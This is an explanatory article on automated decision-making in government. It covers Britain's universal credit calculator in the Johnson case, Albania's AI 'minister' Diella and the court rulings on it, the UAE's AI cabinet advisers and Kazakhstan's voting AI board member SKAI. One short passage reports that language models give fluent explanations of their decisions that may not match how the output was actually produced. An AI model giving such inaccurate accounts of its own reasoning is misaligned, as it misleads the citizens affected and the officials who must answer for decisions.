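# AI and algorithms in public administration: the record of AI ministers, advisers and automated decision systems

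## What it means to give a government decision to a machine

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software for some or all of the steps in deciding a person's case, such as whether she gets a benefit, how much tax she owes or whether an inspector visits. Governments have done this for decades with programs that do little more than arithmetic. More recently they have added statistical models, and AI systems that process and generate text. A few governments have also given software an official title, as Albania did with its AI minister, Diella. Most of the systems that have changed people's lives are untitled software in benefit offices, tax authorities and immigration departments, and the people whose cases they decide often don't know they are being used.

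Delegation here means handing a public decision, or a step in making one, to a machine. The steps matter because an authority rarely hands over all of them at once.

### One claim, from application to appeal

In August 2017 Danielle Johnson, who had a young daughter and had been offered a job as a school dinner lady, applied for universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes her case in unusual detail. A claim like hers passes through five steps. The authority gathers facts, applies a rule or a score to them, issues a decision, sends notice of it, and hears any objection from the claimant.

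Johnson's employer reported every wage payment to the tax authority, which passed the figure to the benefits department. No official asked her each month what she had earned. Universal credit runs in monthly assessment periods that start from the date of the claim. Johnson claimed on 31 August, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next.

The rule came next. As the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2019) explained in its summary of the first judgment, a claimant in her position could keep £192 of earnings in each period, and the department then took 63% of the rest off her benefit:

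award = maximum award − 0.63 × (earnings − £192)

A computer did this sum and fixed the award, and the money followed within seven days of the period's end.

Johnson's school paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. When the month ended on a weekend or bank holiday, the wage arrived early, so two wages fell into one assessment period and none into the next. Her award was about £750 for a period with one wage, about £480 for a period with two, and over £900 for a period with none. She lost money overall because a period with two wages still carried only one £192 allowance, and the allowance for the period with no wage went unused. Each unused allowance cost her 63% of £192, or about £121. In 2018, someone paid at the month's end would have had four periods with no wage and lost about £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson told the court she was losing.

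*Automated Decision Making* (2025), guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints against Australia's federal agencies, recommends that a notice to the person affected include the decision, the findings of fact, the reasons for preferring that outcome, the legal power behind it and the ways to challenge it. A printout of the result is not enough. It would not have helped Johnson, whose figures were arithmetically correct. She needed to know that the date of her claim would decide how much she lost, and nobody at the Jobcentre had told her.

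People took over only when someone objected. Johnson and three other working mothers sued. The High Court held in 2019 that the regulations, properly read, let the department move a wage to the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because Parliament had meant a computer to do the calculation, and a computer could not make that kind of judgement case by case. The design of the software thus helped to settle what the law meant. But the court also held that the minister's refusal to write an exception was irrational. The department had argued that rebuilding its calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting one case by hand would take an hour and a half. Possibly 85,000 claimants had the same problem.

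Universal credit uses software at nearly every step before the objection, and *Universal Credit and Automated Decision Making* adds fraud detection to those uses. Other authorities automate a single step and leave the rest to officials. They may use data matching, which compares a person's records across databases to find discrepancies, or use software to choose which files an official opens.

### The kinds of system

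Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, complain that researchers use "AI" for systems that affect citizens in quite different ways. The systems differ first in where their rules come from.

In a fixed-rule system, people write the rules and the software does not learn from data. Examples include the universal credit calculator and ACCESS, the platform Florida uses to determine eligibility for benefits. When American systems of this type failed, the usual cause was that programmers had coded a rule wrongly or distorted a policy when translating it into code. Rystrøm and colleagues add that a rule anyone can read may still discriminate. Their example is a rule refusing benefits to people out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

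A risk score is a number, usually estimated from past cases, that ranks people by how likely some outcome is. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. Auditors can read those weights. Even experts cannot follow the logic of a more complex model, such as a deep neural network, so auditors have to run test cases through it and examine the results. Both types of model get their weights from old records, so their predictions can repeat past unfairness.

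Language models are AI systems trained on text, such as those behind chatbots. New York City used one in MyCity, a service for business owners, and it wrongly told them that employers could take part of their workers' tips. An authority that uses a language model usually buys it from a company and does not control its training or data. Language models also make it difficult to give reasons for a decision, because a model asked to explain its output will produce a fluent explanation that may not match how it produced that output.

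An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using other software. Estonia is turning Bürokratt, once a simple chatbot with hand-written rules, into a system of this kind that would query state databases and eventually coordinate the agents of different ministries. Somebody has to watch such a system while it runs, and be able to stop it, because it may already have acted many times by the time anyone checks a sample of its decisions.

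### How much the machine settles

The same software can be given very different amounts of power. A practical way to tell how much it has is to ask what happens if no official acts.

| Level | What the machine produces | If no official acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Information, a summary or a comment on the law | Nothing happens |
| Recommending | A proposed decision | Nothing happens until someone adopts it |
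| Deciding subject to review | A decision that an official checks and can change | The decision stands |
| Deciding alone | A decision that no official examines before it takes effect | The decision stands, and the citizen must object |

Johnson's monthly award belongs in the bottom row. Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications belongs higher up and is harder to place. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system's official documents, the software can find an applicant eligible, while immigration officers formally keep their discretion. The officers do not see the system's rules or analysis. This protects them from simply copying the machine but leaves them little to check it with.

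An authority's own label for a system is therefore weak evidence of how much the system decides. If an official approves every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, makes this more likely. Automating an early step can also do harm. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, lists whether to open an investigation among the decisions that call for judgement, alongside whether someone is a fit and proper person to hold a licence.

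### Why a public decision is different

Unlike a bank customer, who can try another bank if she is refused, Johnson could not take her claim to a competing benefits department. The state can also fine people, deport them and take money from their accounts. Administrative law limits this power by requiring that the authority have a legal basis and give reasons, that an office-holder answer for the decision, and that the citizen be able to appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats conditions like these as the grounds on which people accept official authority at all, and on that view even an accurate system is defective if it fails to meet them.

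Software fits some of these conditions awkwardly. OPC requires express authority in legislation before a system may make a decision under it. The law must also name a responsible person by title, usually a minister or the head of the agency, and it typically treats the computer's decision as that person's own. This legal fiction is useful because it gives the citizen somebody to sue. The requirement to give reasons is harder to meet. Language models are good at composing plausible reasons after a decision has been made. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that American law does not accept such reasons and requires the agency's true ones.

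Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to judge a case on its particulars. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists typical signs of it in a statute: the word "may", a choice between several outcomes, or a standard such as the public interest. The official has to decide how much weight to give each fact, so the facts alone do not determine the answer. An Australian advisory council concluded in 2004 that letting a system make a decision is generally suitable only when the decision involves no discretion. The courts have not settled the point, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to take independent legal advice before they automate any discretion.

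### The case for and the case against

Supporters of delegation compare software with the officials who now make the decisions. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe existing procedures as "human algorithms" run by fallible people, and argue that software has to do better than those procedures but need not be perfect. Their example is the American tax service, which in early 2022 still had as many as 35 million of the previous year's returns to process and was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to do it. Software could clear such a backlog and treat like cases alike. It also costs less, and British officials told the court in Johnson's case that automation left more money for the benefits themselves. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and notes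 that a fault in an algorithm, once found, may be easier to correct than a fault in a person. Finally, software cannot take bribes or favour relatives, which was a major argument for choosing Diella.

That case is strong but conditional. Coglianese and Lai's *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) asks officials to decide case by case, and to show that the task suits machine learning and that the change would be an improvement.

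Opponents' first complaint is that automation removes discretion. Legislatures write "may" into a law because they cannot foresee every case, but a programmer has to decide in advance how the system will handle each one. The NSW Ombudsman took up the issue after learning that a state agency had automated a discretionary power to collect unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. The loss of discretion can also go unrecorded. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, found entries that emphasised speed and convenience but gave no guidance on how staff should use their judgement when a system is wrong.

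The second complaint is about errors at scale, and here the two sides do measure different things. Suppose that in 100,000 cases officials make 5,000 errors and software makes 1,000. The software is better on a simple count. But the officials' errors are scattered, and a colleague might have decided the same case correctly. The software's errors may all affect people who share some feature, such as a payday at the end of the month, and recur every time the program runs. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, is the best-known case of an error multiplied in this way.

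The third complaint is that nobody is clearly responsible for the result. The official who relied on the output, the agency that installed the system and the firm that built it share responsibility, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the official may be blamed for something she hardly controlled. Naming a minister in the statute settles whom to sue, but it does not ensure that anyone in the agency understands the program.

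### Five questions to ask of every case

Official announcements tend to leave out details that determine how far these claims are true. Five questions reveal most of those details, and Johnson's case is the first example.

1. What legal power did the system have? British law lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. Elsewhere the power can be difficult even to find. Australia's information commissioner, in the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, recommended that agencies publish the statute they rely on and the type of system they use, down to simple calculators.

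2. What data did it use? Johnson's award rested on her employer's pay reports. The tax authority's guidance told employers to report the contractual payday even when they paid early, and the claimants argued that this would have spared some of them the whole problem.

3. Who signed? Nobody signed Johnson's monthly awards in any ordinary sense. The minister answered for them in court.

4. How did the errors come to light? The court found nothing in the department's planning papers to show that anyone had put the problem of early wages to the minister. It reached the courts because four of the people it hurt brought claims.

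5. How did the authority put them right? From 16 November 2020, as Osborne, in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, explains, new rules allowed the department to spread a double wage over two assessment periods. That helped with future awards. For earlier ones claimants still had to fight: in August 2021 a tribunal upheld four of the department's 2020 decisions against another claimant with the same problem, and it took a further appeal, the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, to set them aside as unlawful and order the department to decide them again.

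## Albania's AI minister

Diella is an AI system that Albania's government launched as a chatbot in January 2025 and has called a minister since September of that year. No government had put software in its cabinet before. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the job of ridding public procurement of corruption. Procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work, has long produced scandals in Albania. By late 2026, the Constitutional Court had found that Diella was not legally a minister. Diella was still mainly a guide to online services, and work on the system that would let it handle tenders was only beginning.

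### From chatbot to cabinet

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs e-Albania, the portal where people request certificates and other public services. In January 2025 the agency added a text chatbot to direct users to the service they needed. A second version, a few months later, could speak and appeared as an animated woman in the traditional dress of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. The actress Anila Bisha provided the face and voice. The chatbot's name, Diella, comes from the Albanian word for sun.

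Rama raised the idea of an AI minister, or even an AI prime minister, in August 2025. He had just won a fourth term on a promise to take Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the EU expects the country to fight corruption before it joins. On 11 September he presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report from that week, he announced that Diella would manage all public tenders and award the contracts, and that tenders would become "100% free of corruption". The government did not explain how people would supervise the software or prevent its manipulation.

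On 18 September parliament met to debate the new cabinet and its programme. Rama played a video of a speech by the avatar, which included the line "I'm not here to replace people, but to help them." Opposition members banged their fists on their desks and shouted over him, and the speaker cut off the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). As a result, parliament did not hold its usual debate on a new government. Eighty-two Socialist members then voted for the government, and the opposition did not vote. Gazment Bardhi, parliamentary leader of the opposition Democratic Party, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy".

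A month later Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", meaning AI assistants for members of parliament. It is unclear whether any exist. Rama did not mention them when he set out the plans for Diella at a press conference in May 2026.

### What the software does

Diella uses OpenAI's language models, which Microsoft supplies through its Azure cloud service. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, also attributes the chatbot to AKSHI and the two companies' technology. AKSHI contributed the workflows and scripts that guide the model's response to each kind of request.

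When a user asks for a certificate, the model interprets the request and the workflow links it to a service on e-Albania. The portal's older software then produces the document, which carries an electronic seal. The language model does not write the certificate or decide whether the user is entitled to it. If it misinterprets the request, the user may land on the wrong form, but the official records do not change.

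Diella had 972,000 interactions up to September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing its seal, according to the government's website, as quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that a November 2026 video message in the avatar's voice put the totals since the launch at more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 sealed documents. About 300,000 of the interactions had taken place in the previous 17 days, after the release of version 4.0.

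These totals work out to a little over 4,000 uses of the chatbot a day before the appointment, and about the same between the appointment and the release of version 4.0, so the ministerial title does not seem to have brought in more users. The new version did, and the government puts its use at around 20,000 interactions a day. These are the government's own counts, and they don't show how many users got what they came for.

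Version 4.0 also lets users describe what they need in ordinary language. Diella then opens the right service and helps them through the steps until the document is ready. This is close to the kind of agent Estonia is building, but Diella is still helping with an application, and the title of minister gave it no power to make decisions.

### Two sentences in two decrees

Diella's legal basis is a short provision in two decrees. President Bajram Begaj's decree no. 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister of artificial intelligence called Diella. Decree no. 333 of 15 September, which appointed the cabinet, repeated the provision. Neither decree gave the software any powers.

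Sali Berisha of the Democratic Party called the decree unprecedented and accused the president of gravely violating the constitution, according to *Berisha dërgon “Diellën” në Kushtetuese*. Thirty-nine of the party's MPs then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down both provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility not found in the constitution or in statute. They also argued that the decrees sidestepped the rules for appointing ministers, since a program cannot meet the conditions for the office.

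The court considered the case in May 2026 and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's notice. The judges considered three powers that might have let them hear the case and found that none applied.

The court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules, but the provisions on Diella addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule. It can also settle disputes between state bodies over who holds which power. It accepted that such a dispute may exist even when the bodies deny it, but the 39 members were not a party to one and had not lost any power of their own. Finally, it can check whether someone may hold a constitutional office such as minister, but it found no office-holder here, regardless of the decrees' wording.

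The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform that helps to process data in procurement and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Diella is not a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisation, its own assets and legal responsibility for its acts, and Diella has none of these.

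The court found that it could not examine, on the grounds available, whether the appointment was constitutional. *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, a Bosnian report by ATV, rightly points out that the court therefore never confirmed that it was. The court left the provisions in place because, on the majority's reading, they had created nothing that it could strike down.

The majority also described how public bodies may use AI. It held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the conditions. There must be a clear and foreseeable legal framework, above all where the output may affect people's rights. Institutions must guarantee human oversight, protect personal data, prevent discrimination, and be able to suspend a system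 if someone may have tampered with its data. The official or body to which the law gives the power remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse.

Under these remarks, the government could not cite the two decrees as authority for software to award a contract. It would need proper legislation, and an official would still have to answer for the award.

One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped once it found that the provisions laid down no general rule. The applicants had not asked about disputes between state bodies or about eligibility for office, and the judge warned that ruling on those points might prevent others from bringing them to court later.

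Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration work, so the title could not be treated as a matter of image.

The dissenters rightly object that if the title has no legal effect, the government can go on using it and there is no office for anyone to challenge. The majority does not answer this objection. The government did go on using the title. The video message with the new usage figures was shown at the presentation of a procurement reform in the same month that the court published its reasons, and news reports again introduced the speaker as Minister Diella.

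### The actress's lawsuit

Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has brought the other court case, against the cabinet, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company that worked on the project. Diella cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. Bisha does not deny signing a contract. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, it covered the e-Albania platform and expired on 31 December 2025.

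She objects that, from September 2025, the government used an image recorded for a help service to represent a member of the cabinet. She also alleges that the use continued after the contract had expired. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that she wants 1 million euros. She says she has been harassed online, and that strangers in the street call her Diella and believe she is in the government.

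The government denies misusing Bisha's likeness. Its spokeswoman, Manjola Hasa, called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance for a court to settle it. Albanian law, which follows European data protection standards, treats a person's face and voice as personal data. Elton Peppo, a law professor in Tirana whom Ta Nea cites, considers any use beyond the agreed period or purpose a violation. If the contract is as Bisha describes it, his view would support both her complaints. In early March 2026 Tirana's administrative court refused to order an immediate halt to Diella but let the main case go ahead.

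### The system that Diella is supposed to run

Rama gave his fullest account of the procurement plans in May 2026, at a press conference whose transcript the government published as *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications. The World Bank, which reviews the projects it helps to finance, had issued a "no objection", which cleared the way for building the system. The Bank assessed the design, since there was no working system to test.

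The plan covers a public purchase from start to finish. At present, a firm that wants to bid has to collect documents from various offices. Diella would instead gather the information from more than 40 public registries and keep it ready for the firm to release with a click. Rama argues that officials could then no longer tamper with a firm's papers. This handling of documents is probably the most solid part of the plan, because officials could no longer lose a certificate and then exclude the bidder for not having it. It also needs little AI, since it mostly consists of fetching records from databases.

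The next steps Rama listed are harder: drafting the technical specifications, calculating the contract's maximum budget, and reviewing and evaluating the bids. Diella would do all this "quickly, accurately, and impartially", and then monitor how the firm carried out the contract. Drafting and evaluation can involve a good deal of judgement. For instance, someone has to decide how much a longer guarantee is worth against a lower price, and whether a requirement is reasonable or happens to suit a single supplier. Rama promised that every step would be traceable, and that anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

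He also announced a new wholly state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, which would operate alongside AKSHI. It would hire specialists for the project and pay them more than any private firm would. He set a deadline within the government's current term and promised details in the coming weeks. In August, IntelliNews found that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

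On 17 November 2026 Rama presented what the government calls the centralised procurement model. It extends the role of the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised state body that already runs tenders ministries used to run themselves. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) describes the model as a change in how the state plans and carries out its tenders. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risk and prepare documents, the next budget would include the new system for the first time, and work to establish it was beginning. Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for various procurement processes. The public broadcaster's report, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026), says it will arrive "soon". Fourteen months after the AI minister's appointment, the government had a specification, a lender's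 clearance, a purchasing body run by people and a plan to start building the system.

Its description of Diella's role had changed along the way.

| Date | What Diella would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Manage and award all public tenders | The government gave no details |
| May 2026 | Draft specifications, calculate budgets, review and evaluate bids | Review the process by hand if someone objects |
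| November 2026 | Oversee procedures with Gjoni; AI would analyse risk and prepare documents | Follow and check the process by hand if they have concerns |

Rama acknowledged the change. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen. He expected a phase in which losing firms would want to inspect every page, and hoped they would eventually accept that they had lost fairly.

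This concession is real but limited. A manual check for anyone who complains is a form of appeal. It does not require an official to examine an award before it takes effect, so a contract that nobody challenged could go through without any person having judged it. Rama still aimed for procurement carried out entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*, also from November 2026. The firmest statement that people remain responsible came from the Constitutional Court. How the government would reconcile that principle with Rama's aim depended on legislation and software that did not yet exist.

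### The government's procurement figures

At the May press conference Rama argued that Albanian procurement already compared well with the rest of Europe. His main figure was the share of contracts with a single bidder, which he put at 23.5% in Albania and 32.3% on average in the EU. A high share is a common warning sign, because a firm without competitors can charge more and a rigged tender often drives competitors away. Rama's figure would place Albania close to Sweden (22.9%) and Germany (22.6%), and well below the EU countries with the highest shares, which ranged from 35.8% to 57.4%. He added that Albanian procedures attracted 3.7 bidders on average, against 3.2 in the EU, and that 12% of public works procedures in 2025 had one bidder, against 14%.

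The figures cover tenders that people ran before the new system existed, so none of these results can be credited to Diella. Rama did not directly attribute them to Diella, and he said the Central Purchasing Operator had played a special role in the savings that the head of the procurement agency had reported. But he presented the figures alongside the plans for Diella, and a listener could easily have connected them.

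The comparison with the EU also needs care. Earlier in the same speech, Rama cited a finding by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, that more than 40% of EU tenders over a ten-year period had a single bidder, well above 32.3%. Both numbers may be right if they cover different years or different sets of contracts, since large and small contracts, for example, attract different numbers of bidders. But the comparison then depends heavily on which set the Albanian 23.5% resembles, and Rama gave no year for that figure and did not explain which contracts it counted. Albania may well do better than the EU average, but the speech alone does not establish that.

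Even a sound figure would measure competition, not honesty. A tender will look competitive if firms that have agreed on a winner all submit bids, or if a losing bidder is frightened out of appealing. Albanian prosecutors suspect something like this in tenders run by AKSHI, the agency that built Diella.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's Special Prosecution Office, SPAK, which handles corruption and organised crime, took action against eight people over tenders at AKSHI. The agency's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. The Tirana Times reported that prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's purchasing.

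They accuse two other men, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of organising and directing the scheme. The two face heavier charges: coercing competitors, unlawfully depriving someone of liberty, violating the equality of bidders, participating in a structured criminal group and laundering money. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported that both had escaped arrest.

In the summer of 2026, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, published its own investigation, which IntelliNews summarises. Prosecutors allege that senior AKSHI officials rigged tenders for the group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Property, vehicles,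 bank accounts and cash worth more than 40 million euros are under seizure orders.

By then prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and had also charged two owners of technology companies. None of the accused had been indicted, so no court had tried the allegations. The investigation was still open in mid-September, when the Spanish news agency EFE marked Diella's first year in office with a report that ABC Color published as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

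The suspect tenders do not include the contract work on Diella, and nobody has alleged that the chatbot did anything wrong, so headlines about a corrupt AI minister go too far. Diella is connected to the affair through AKSHI, which controls the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella, and whose leaders are accused of the offence that Diella is supposed to prevent. Rama responded to the accusations by saying "we have to wait and see", according to Jakes's report for The New York Times, *Diella's creators accused of corruption*.

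### Whether software would help

Rama's case for Diella rests on Albania's size. In a country of 2.3 million people, an official who evaluates bids is likely to know some of the bidders or their relatives. In a New York Times interview quoted by Ta Nea, he called Albania "a country of cousins" and said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 he also defended Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

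The AKSHI allegations partly support this argument. If the prosecutors are right, officials steered contracts to a favoured group, and a competitor who complained was in physical danger. With a system that applied published criteria to every bid and logged each step, an official would have less influence over contracts to sell, and she could point to the criteria and the log if anyone threatened her. A losing firm could compare its treatment with the winner's.

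Critics reply that the pressure would move to whoever controls the software. People still choose the criteria, decide which registries count as correct, approve the specifications and hold the passwords. If only one firm can meet a specification, the wrong bidder will win however impartially the software evaluates the bids, and its use may make the result look more respectable. Some Albanians on social media pointed to this weakness, more or less as a joke, when Rama announced the appointment, predicting that even Diella would be corrupted. Moving the work to a new company may help if its managers are honest and independent, but the state will still own the company, and its managers could face the same offers and threats as AKSHI's.

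Rama and his critics disagree less than they appear to about what would make the system trustworthy. He promises complete traceability and manual checks, and they want to know who answers for a decision and who can inspect it. Much depends on details that the government had not publicly settled: whether losing firms will see the criteria and the logs, whether the body that hears their complaints will be independent of the one that runs the system, and whether it can suspend an award while it investigates. Even with these safeguards, the software could not prevent some kinds of corruption. The entrepreneur whose kidnapping prosecutors are investigating already had a right of appeal, but he needed protection from people who, according to the prosecutors, wanted him to stop using it.

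## AI advisers and board members in other governments

Most other governments that have given software a title have made it an adviser. An adviser's output binds nobody, and a named person takes the decision, so the role avoids most of the legal trouble that followed Diella's appointment in Albania. Kazakhstan went further and announced that an AI system would have a vote on the board of its largest state fund. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the broadest programme, with AI advisers in the cabinet and a plan to use AI agents to run half of the federal government's work.

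### The UAE's advisory cabinet member

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions as these bodies made them and give technical advice, but he did not mention giving it a vote.

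The government was already bringing AI into lawmaking. In April 2025 the cabinet had approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose staff were to build a single map of federal and local laws and link each law to related court rulings, procedures and public services. Software could then follow a law's effects and suggest amendments, which people would still have to adopt. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, a forecast that does not cover the quality of the laws. Eighteen months later, projects in "regulatory intelligence" were still under development, according to the state news agency's report on a progress review (WAM, 2026).

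In April 2026 the government set itself a much larger target. It wants half of its "work sectors, services and operations" to adopt agents within two years, for what WAM called "more autonomous execution and decision-making". Progress will be hard to check because a sector, a service and an operation are different kinds of unit. Passport renewal might count as one service whether a thousand people use it or a million, and an agent that fills in a form might count the same as one that approves it. The Ministerial Development Council became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development and took on supervision of AI projects across the federal government.

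On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, does not explain whether the advisers replace the National AI System or are a new version of it.

The cabinet approved a second system at the same meeting, and it may matter more. It is for issuing cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from agents and the AI advisers, so that work continues without interruption and decisions come quickly. The official account describes it in one sentence and does not include the rules for how decisions are issued. The software might only do clerical work, preparing decisions and sending them to ministers to approve between meetings. Or it might issue routine decisions unless a minister objects,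 in which case it would no longer be merely advisory.

In November the cabinet adopted FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies are to build and run their AI tools. It also reviewed the launch plan for Mira, a personal assistant that will let people deal with the government in their own words. Federal departments must connect their services to Mira in time for its release starting in March 2027, The National reported, and the first services will include work permits, passports, health care and education. Later that month 17 partners joined the programme, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

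English-language reports called the technology on FedAI "agentic" in October and "assistive" in November. The difference matters to work permit applicants because an agent with enough authority could grant or refuse a permit.

### How the advice reaches UAE ministers

A ministry or another federal body submits a proposal to the ministerial council, which reviews it and makes a recommendation to the cabinet. The AI advisers support both the council and the cabinet. They assess the proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental impact and compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities. They also connect it to relevant past cabinet decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers then receive a final recommendation on each subject, and the system later monitors how officials carry out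 the decision.

The advisers draw only on approved sources. This should keep out unreliable material, but it gives whoever approves the sources considerable influence over what ministers read. Combining the work of 32 advisers into one recommendation raises a similar problem. If a new road is assessed as good for the economy but bad for the environment, weighing the two is a political judgement even if software does it. The official account does not cover who sets the weights, whether ministers see where the advisers disagree, or whether ministers must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

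Soon after the launch, WAM asked experts from a national training programme about responsibility. Mohammed Alketbi, who works on agents, said the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Sultan AlRaeesi, a specialist in AI policy, wanted clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability as the system's role grew. Both broadly supported the project, so AlRaeesi's request suggests that the rules still needed work.

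The UAE government has not published results showing whether the AI system's advice is good. It publishes figures on digital services, such as 308 million transactions and 92% satisfaction with priority services, but these cover 2025, before the system was due to join the cabinet. The announcements include no example of a recommendation, no count of the recommendations that ministers rejected, and no decision that changed because of one. Outside pressure to release such information is weak. The UAE has no political parties, and its Federal National Council can only advise on legislation.

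### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government is the only shareholder of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund through which it controls the main national companies. The fund had $88 billion in assets at the end of 2025. In October 2025 it presented SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, as an independent digital board member with the right to vote.

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses the fund's internal rules, outside regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, without a connection to the open internet. For each agenda item, SKAI writes an opinion and then votes based on it.

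A person with SKAI's connections would not qualify as an "independent" director, who is normally someone without ties to the company or its owner and can therefore oppose the management. The fund introduced SKAI and supplied its documents, a company in the fund's portfolio runs the hardware, and a government ministry owns the language model. In an interview with Fergana News, the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko pointed out that people also write SKAI's instructions and that the public will never learn their wording. IT specialists who spoke to the same outlet called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one of them thought a system trained on well-organised data could be useful.

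SKAI's first board meeting, chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, dealt with the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. The government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), attributes to SKAI figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The account also gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. A buyer would normally have at least one contract per supplier, so the 414 is probably wrong. The mistake may have come from SKAI, from its data or from whoever typed the notice.

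SKAI also forecast that the year's purchases would far exceed the plan. Qazinform's *PM Bektenov tasks enhancing control over implementation of Samruk-Kazyna Fund’s major projects* reports that they came to about 2.2 trillion tenge, double the previous year's total. The forecast may well have been right, but it took into account a large locomotive purchase that the fund already knew about.

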